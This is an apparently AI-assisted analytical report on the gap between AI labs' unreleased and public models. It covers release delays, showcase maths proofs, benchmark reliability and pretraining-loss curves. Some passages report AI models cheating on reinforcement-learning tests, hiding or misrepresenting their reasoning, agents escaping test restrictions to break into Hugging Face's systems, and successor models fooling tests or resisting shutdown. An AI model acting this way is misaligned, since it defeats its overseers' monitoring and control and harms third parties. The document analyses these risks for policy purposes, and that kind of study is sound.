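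OpenAI said it would keep building versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model is at least as capable as the one OpenAI shelved, the decision delayed public access to the new abilities by a month or two.

Jackson worries more that other companies may not be so careful. Anthropic could take advantage of a delay at OpenAI, and the companies further behind have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, attributes a similar argument to OpenAI, that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, while under common rules each lab would know what its rivals had to do. When one lab holds back and another releases, the first has a large gap between its public and unreleased models, but the best public model from any lab may still be close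 to the best in existence.

### What employees told Axios

The most direct challenge to the commercial argument came from inside the companies. *Scoop*, an Axios article of November 24 (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some people questioned whether to train new models at all.

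The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. The second is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it, and developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage and had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the quoted replies, neither spokesperson denied that their company had much stronger unreleased models.

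The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees alarmed by a model are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than those who find it a modest improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both released record-setting models earlier that month, so sources who spoke before those releases may have been comparing the hidden models with weaker public ones. The report doesn't contradict the small lead Anthropic disclosed for Model 2, because that figure was more than four months old.

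If the sources are right, the companies wanted to release their best models but held them back for safety rather than commercial advantage. Mills also describes a solution that some insiders favor, in which companies would keep frontier models internal and offer the public products for business, science and mathematics. A company that can sell what a hidden model produces has much less need to sell access to the model, which would weaken the commercial pressure for release in the long run.

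### Whether holding models back is safer

The main safety argument for delay is that it gives people time to prepare. AI Frontiers called this period an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the newest models to find and repair software flaws before attackers could exploit them with the same models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, describes a "defender's window" in which defenders have a temporary advantage. A limited release serves this purpose better than keeping the model entirely inside the company, because defenders need to use it.

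Around the end of June 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. It tentatively recommends that nobody delay public release without also slowing development and internal deployment. The essay argues that when a company uses a model internally to help develop a more capable successor, a model that has harmful goals or serves only a few people can pass either trait on. A check just before public release would come too late, because by then a successor capable of taking over may be able to fool the tests or defeat attempts to stop its release.

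Delaying a release also has drawbacks, according to the essay. It leaves the public and most of government with an outdated idea of what AI can do and concentrates the best systems in a few hands. Outside researchers can't study those systems or use them for safety work. The essay's main example is Mythos Preview, which has been in internal use since February 24, 2026. The essay argues that the model posed little risk of global catastrophe and that it would have been better to release it soon after training.

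The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces the short-term danger from people who would use AI to make biological weapons or attack computers. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because regular releases help society learn about the risks, while a sudden jump after a long delay could catch it unprepared. The essay says the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research at rival companies, which can use a public model or distill it. It also acknowledges that delaying release might make it easier to delay internal use later.

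Much of the disagreement about delaying a model's release is over which danger is greater. A delay looks sensible to someone mainly worried about what criminals and terrorists might do in the next few months, especially if defenders get early access. It looks much worse to someone who fears what an AI might do inside the company that built it, because the company keeps using the model during the delay.

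An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for the second concern. During OpenAI's internal security tests, AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models that played a key role was unreleased and has never had a public name, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Keeping that model from the public did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's pause in training that August came closer to what the essay recommends, since it slowed development as well as release.

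The essay goes further for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, proposing that companies release them publicly before using them for their own research. Companies usually use new models internally first, so a lab that agreed would give up the head start that participants in Field and colleagues' study most often cited as a reason for secrecy.

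## What a feat by an unreleased model shows

Most unreleased models never come to public notice, and those that do have usually done something impressive enough for the company to announce. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used unreleased models to solve old problems in mathematics. Mills presents such results as a public display of how powerful these models are. The results are evidence, but they support a narrower conclusion than Mills's.

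A published result proves that some system could do the task once. That system includes the model, the software that runs many copies of it at once, the computing budget, and the people who choose the problem and steer the work. The result doesn't show how often the system fails at similar problems, what it would cost an ordinary customer, or whether the model is any better at other kinds of work.

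Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in 1,000. A company that keeps trying will spend an average of $1 million before it succeeds. (If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$.) The solution will look just like one that a far better system found on its first attempt.

This strategy works only if the company can recognize a correct solution cheaply. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so the 999 failures cost money but do no other harm. A client who received 1,000 draft contracts would need a lawyer to find the one sound one. Success at mathematics can therefore make a model look more useful than it would be in most jobs.

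### What outsiders can check

Many of the 2026 proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can verify every step. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Volunteers first confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then compiled the code and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this took about a day, and dozens of people reproduced the compilation. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate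 check on university computers and links to scripts that anyone can use to repeat it.

So nobody has to trust Anthropic about the theorem. But the code doesn't record how many attempts the model made or how much Alpöge helped, and outsiders depend on what he and the company choose to tell them about both.

Benchmark scores for an unreleased model are weaker evidence, because usually only the company can reproduce them. Published scores can also change. Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the score listed for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, on one test fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal. Anyone who doubted the figure could rerun the test because Fable 5.1 was on sale, but outsiders can't do this with a model they have no access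 to.

Scores from invited testers such as METR are more trustworthy than the company's own, but the model may change or disappear before anyone else can repeat the test.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI previewed o3, one of the first reasoning models, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested both versions on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for the AI of the time. Epoch AI tested the released version on FrontierMath, its collection of difficult, unpublished math problems, but the December score on that test came from OpenAI.

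| Test | Version of o3 | Score | Computing used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview | 75.7% | 6 attempts, about 335,000 tokens per task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview | 87.5% | 1,024 attempts, about 57 million tokens per task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Release, low setting | 41% | Less than the preview |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Release, medium setting | 53% | Less than the preview |
| FrontierMath | Preview | Just over 25% | "Aggressive" settings, amount undisclosed |
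| FrontierMath | Release | About 10% | Probably less than the preview |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the preview results. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the higher score came from making 170 times as many attempts, not from longer reasoning in each one. The extra computing raised the score by about 12 points.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the preview cost to run. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's successor, estimated $20,000 per task for the more expensive setting. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported a revised estimate of about $30,000, based on the price of a different OpenAI model. ARC Prize later used the price of yet another model and got $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person to solve such a puzzle.

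The released o3 differed from the preview. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the public version was tuned for chat and had less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released model on them. Any of these differences could have lowered the released model's score, and the published results don't separate their effects.

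At its high setting, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, close to the preview's score, but it tended to finish the easier puzzles and time out on the rest. If the missing answers are counted as wrong, its score is about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard for this reason.

FrontierMath had similar problems and also a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the questions and could see the solutions to all but 50. When Epoch AI got its much lower score for the released model, it suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 rather than 290), according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower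 score that matched Epoch AI's, BusinessGhana reported, but the headline number was 25%.

Readers also couldn't tell what a score meant, because they couldn't see the problems. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that a score might rise from 30% to 60% because the model had become much better at math, or because it had become slightly better and solved more of the unexpectedly simple questions.

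The December scores were far too high as a forecast of the coming product, but they still showed the direction of progress, since even 10% on FrontierMath was about five times what other models had scored in December. The preview showed what OpenAI's methods could do with a great deal of computing, and the public got part of that capability four months later.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Each company's model solved the same five problems, for 35 points out of 42. OpenAI ran its own evaluation, in which three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's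 result was official. Outsiders could also read OpenAI's solutions and judge them for themselves.

OpenAI's statements about release were as informative as the result. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, called the system an experimental research model in a thread that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. Wei said that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "many months". A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded that GPT-5 might be significantly behind what OpenAI had internally. That was a reasonable inference, at least for mathematics, but it didn't follow that the experimental model was better at anything else or fit to be a product.

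Google's customers first got a weaker version with nearly the same name as the medal-winning system. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reported on September 17, 2025, that a "lightweight version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was available to subscribers of Google's most expensive plan. In late November, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model, and reported that it too had solved five of the six problems. Comparable ability in this one subject thus became publicly available about four months after the announcements, from a company that had made neither.

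### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

OpenAI disclosed more about this result than is usual. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" that had been training only since August 28. OpenAI started the agents on September 1, two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, so its new flagship was not its best model even on the day of release. This is some of the clearest evidence of a capability gap between any lab's internal and released models, but it doesn't show how large the gap is, because OpenAI published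 no benchmark scores for the internal model.

OpenAI also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through, so no single checkpoint achieved the whole feat.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. In OpenAI's account, people did not supply the key mathematical ideas, but they made important decisions. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, some trying to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others trying to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations) in about 50 hours, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex to collect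 the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.

The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens from all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The true cost could be higher or lower, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

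The biggest unknown is how much of the success was due to the better model. OpenAI did not report trying to solve the problem with 10,000 agents running on GPT-6 Astra. It used that model only to translate the finished proof into Lean, which took 17 hours. If GPT-6 Astra could also have found the proof, the result mostly shows what huge amounts of computing power and good organization can do, but if it would have failed, the result is evidence of a large gap between the models. OpenAI's description of a "step change" in its benchmarks favors a large gap, but a comparison on the same problem would be much better evidence.

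It is also somewhat unclear what the model had learned from other people. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realized the rumor was related to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work. It thought de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule this out.

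### The Riemann hypothesis

Much less is known about the Claude model behind the Riemann proof. Mills describes it as an unreleased "research" version, which could mean anything from a slightly modified public model to a new generation. The amount of computing is also unknown.

The human contribution appears to have been large. A Quanta Magazine report, summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), describes months of repeated work in which Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided Claude. The report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI published in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The result therefore shows what the model could do with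 one specialist, but not what it could do alone or with a less skilled partner.

Unusually, Anthropic had already published a failure on the same problem. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 10, 2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, which says that all the important solutions ("zeros") of a certain equation lie on one line. The model did prove that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

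The full proof came 14 weeks later. A better model could explain the progress, but so could more help or more computing. The August attempt began with a staff member's challenge to "take a real stab" at the problem, while the November proof followed months of expert guidance, so the time between them is not a reliable measure of how fast Anthropic's models improved.

Anthropic disclosed more about another mathematical project, in which agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. It said the agents ran on an internal research model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1" and used about six billion output tokens in a little under two weeks. That many tokens would cost $300,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Since the agents had roughly the abilities of a model on sale, the feat is no sign of a hidden lead. Outsiders would have learned more about Anthropic's capability gap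 from a similar statement about the Riemann model than they can from that model's proof.

### Cohen–Lenstra

On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some number systems, a number can break down into primes in more than one way, and structures called class groups measure how far a system is from unique factorization. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups for each odd prime. Mathematicians had already proved the case of the prime 3 in 1971. DeepMind's paper proves that the average for the prime 5 is 2, as predicted.

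The agents ran on an unreleased version of Google's Gemini 4, under a system called Cogentic. Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University, steered them with help from a second agent system, Aletheia2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that Pagano was the only human collaborator and that Cogentic wrote the main theorems in Lean. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026), DeepMind had not posted the Lean code by December 5. Outsiders could read the 261-page written proof but could not rerun the computer check.

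Outsiders don't know how much compute was used or how the internal Gemini 4 differs from the public one. The internal version might be a stronger checkpoint, or much the same model with a larger compute budget. The Cohen–Lenstra result is therefore weaker evidence of a capability gap than the Navier–Stokes result, where OpenAI at least said that the model was better than its public flagship.

It is also hard to tell how much Pagano mattered. A week earlier, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic produced from the problem statements alone, without a human mathematician, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. Perhaps the Cohen–Lenstra problem was too hard for the system alone, or nobody had run the system on it without a mathematician.

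### Selection and the reasons to publish

Companies mostly publish successes, so outsiders see the best results without knowing how many attempts they came from. If a system has a probability $p$ of solving each problem and the company tries $n$ of them, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A system that solves only 1% of the problems it tries has about a 95% chance of solving at least one in 300 tries. Its developer can then announce a breakthrough even though the system failed at nearly everything. Similarly, OpenAI's list of 377 results is impressive, but readers can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing the number of problems attempted.

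OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement gives some information about the failures. About 170 billion of the 300 billion output tokens went to other problems. That work produced the Euler result, but it didn't solve any of the other Millennium problems. OpenAI moved the agents away from those problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so this doesn't show that the model was unable to solve them.

A feat therefore sets a lower bound on the best that a company's systems can do, but it is weak evidence of how well they perform on average. The company may have achieved better results without announcing them.

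A company usually gains from publicity. A famous proof can attract investors and customers, and it can persuade researchers elsewhere that they would have better models to work with if they joined. OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing its proof, saying it was important to inform the world about the pace of progress. It could have had both motives, but either way it has no commercial reason to describe the failures in as much detail as the success.

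But announcing a result, or even letting news of it leak, can help rivals. In early September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved only a version of the Euler problem. An exaggerated rumor about their result led OpenAI to turn its newest model to the same field, and within a week OpenAI had solved the bigger problem. Anyone working on an unpublished result now has a good reason to say nothing until it is finished.

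Other reasons for delay are harder for outsiders to see. Alpöge wrote that the timing of the Riemann announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. He called the timing "horrible" but said he could not have lived with waiting longer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Anthropic therefore had a model capable of this work by November 20 at the latest, and may have had one for weeks or months before then.

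## What published pretraining loss reveals

It is hard to tell from a single famous proof whether the model behind it was much better than the last. In November 2026 OpenAI published more systematic evidence, the pretraining loss of its main models since 2022 and of one it had not released. Anthropic responded 12 days later with its own pretraining loss curve. Outsiders can't rerun the measurements, but they can follow them over time and compare them with other evidence.

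### Loss and perplexity

To measure loss, a company takes held-out text, meaning text that it kept out of the training data, and records how much probability the pretrained model gives to each token that actually comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words, and the number that matters is the probability it gives to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. For a text of $N$ tokens,

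$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

Researchers also call pretraining loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A lower loss is better, but real text is never fully predictable, so even an ideal model would have a loss above zero.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to the correct tokens at three successive positions. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.03 and the perplexity is 2.81. The 10% token contributes nearly three quarters of the total. A model can therefore lower its loss a lot by predicting a few hard tokens better.

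Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{0.99}\approx 2.69$, and a loss of 0.76 to $e^{0.76}\approx 2.14$. These conversions assume natural logarithms, which Raschka uses to explain OpenAI's chart and training software usually uses. With base-2 logarithms, a loss of 0.99 would correspond to a perplexity of 1.99.

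The difference between a loss of 0.99 and 0.76 applies to every token, so it compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model typically gives the actual text a probability $e^{23}$ times higher, or about 10 billion times. Loss also measures compression, because a program can store predictable text in fewer bits. Each token takes 1.43 bits on average at a loss of 0.99 and 1.10 at 0.76, so the file is 23% smaller.

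### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published its figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His central argument is that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, so progress in compression is the key to understanding progress in AI.

OpenAI's test text was a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Private code is useful here because copies of it are unlikely to have entered the training data from the web. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and the other columns below follow from the formula.

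| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

The last row is a forecast with no track record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI found out the value for mathematics afterwards.

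Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The chart shows a very large drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model.

That last gap makes the chart useful for judging hidden models. OpenAI had published no benchmark scores for the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof, whereas the essay gives results for an unreleased model and the public ones on the same text. The chart doesn't settle how much better the internal model would be as a product, because the results were measured before post-training.

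### The acceleration in 2026

Two days after the essay, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the internal model, and the lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

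At the later rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. If the internal model's loss were 0.02 lower than GPT-6.2's (a hypothetical figure), the internal model would be about seven weeks ahead at the later rate but 11 months ahead at the earlier one.

The multiple of seven is less certain than the overall pattern. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier trend line also combines two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the line predicts for more than three and a half years, and then hardly moved. The fast improvement in 2026 was therefore partly a return to a pace OpenAI had seen before.

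Release dates can distort the slope too, since pretraining ends well before release. Suppose OpenAI finishes two pretraining runs six months apart, and the second has a loss 0.08 lower, an improvement of 0.16 a year. If the company takes four months to release the first model and two to release the second, the releases are only four months apart, and the improvement appears to be 0.24 a year. A company that shortens its release lags will seem to be speeding up its research.

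### The catch-up explanation

A steeper curve could mean that AI is now speeding up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once in a model called Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then the company also had far more computing power than its earlier runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession.

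gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its report. The timing is plausible. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates for the largest training runs are usually three or four months.

The saved-up research probably can't explain the whole fall in loss. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5, from the first half of 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the improvement came in later models. The larger training runs in gw's account must explain much of the rest, unless research had sped up by then.

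gw also guesses that the model that solved Navier–Stokes was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. OpenAI said that model had been training only since August 28, four days before its agents started on the problem. If pretraining takes months, the date must refer to the start of post-training. On this guess, OpenAI had finished GPT-6.2's pretraining by late August, more than two months before the public could use the model.

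The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If the fast rate continues, OpenAI's loss will fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months. If 2026 was a one-time catch-up, the average over the whole period is a better guide. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, or a little under 0.06 a year, and at that rate the same drop would take 12 to 17 months. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A few more models should help decide between the explanations, because a company can use up its backlog only once.

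### Possible errors in the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for the change. Without a correction, fewer and longer tokens would make newer models look worse. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well has a loss of 910/900, or about 1.01 per token.

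The tokenizer change could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the long plateau look flatter than it was. It doesn't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in the opposite direction.

Ord's other concern was that OpenAI tested its models on code. Newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three correlated strongly. This suggests the code problem is minor, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more sharply than those models' developers did.

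### Why benchmark indices show no matching break

If OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026, one would expect their benchmark scores to have done the same. But METR found no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. The top ECI scores of November 2026 were above Epoch AI's trend, but by far less than a sevenfold acceleration would produce.

On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a short research note. According to Techkoll, they hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so both include gains of this kind.

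In a simplified example, OpenAI's models gain 14 points on an index every year. Nearly all of the gain in 2024 and 2025 comes from better reasoning, while half of the gain in 2026 comes from better pretraining. The index rises in a straight line even though the pretraining loss curve bends sharply.

This explanation requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up, which would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from one to the other. If it is right, benchmarks that strictly limit the length of answers should show a clearer break in 2026. Another possibility is that a lower loss on OpenAI's code doesn't raise scores much on most benchmarks. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent the whole organization.

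### Anthropic's curve

After OpenAI's essay, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and the other labs to publish their own figures. Some people suspected that Anthropic had already shown its own to outsiders. METR had inspected the company that autumn, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, guessed that this evidence included loss figures, but said he had no private information.

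Anthropic published its curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, calls OpenAI's data a valuable contribution and says he is "responding in kind".

Comparing the two curves doesn't show which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a model can have a lower loss simply because its test was easier. The companies may also split text into tokens differently.

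oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Even the slopes need some care. Suppose one model improves on hard tokens from an average loss of 1.6 to 1.4, and its loss on trivial tokens is zero. In company A's code half the tokens are hard, so the overall loss falls from 0.80 to 0.70. In company B's code three quarters are hard, and the loss of the same model falls from 1.20 to 1.05. B's curve is 50% steeper, but the percentage improvement is 12.5% in both cases. It is therefore safer to compare each company's current slope with its own earlier one.

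METR made this kind of comparison in an update to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thought the difference might be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

Anthropic's smaller change in slope supports part of the catch-up explanation, since a company that had not stalled would have less of a backlog to apply. But if catching up were the only cause, Anthropic's curve shouldn't have become steeper at all. Something else, such as more computing power or help from AI, may have improved pretraining at both companies.

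Outsiders could compare the companies directly if both ran their base models on the same new text and reported the loss per character or byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. Ivanov could do something similar for open-weight models because anyone can download them. For closed models, the companies or an evaluator with access would have to do it.

### Abilities that loss doesn't measure

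Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Figures that oaoage took from the article illustrate this with OpenAI's models. The losses are on OpenAI's scale, and the AECI scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
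| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points better, which is more than a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. The reinforcement learning that made o1 a reasoning model hardly affects how well the base model predicts code. Pachocki also acknowledges in his essay that reasoning at length does not reduce a model's perplexity.

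Ranking models by loss can even put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, more than a year's improvement at the pre-2026 rate, yet its AECI score is 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The internal model's loss on OpenAI's chart is therefore best read as an estimate of the model's potential. The model should be stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI gives it the same post-training, but with less thorough post-training it might well be worse at many tasks, despite its better base.

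Pretraining loss also doesn't show whether a model is fit for release. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra is one of them, the two models have the same pretraining loss, even though OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for the public and put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale.

### Loss as a limit on AI development

Pachocki published the data partly to support a proposal: OpenAI would like the labs to set common limits, defined by loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to exceed a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that.

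Loss has some advantages for this purpose. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can also track loss during training, so it can stop before the model is finished. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought loss was a better basis for limits than computing power alone. If a company finds a way to train twice as efficiently, it can build a better model without exceeding a limit on computing power, but a limit on loss would still constrain it.

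According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan lists three drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change it by setting up training or formatting the test differently, and a limit would push development toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The third concern is consistent with the cheating in reinforcement learning that employees described to Axios.

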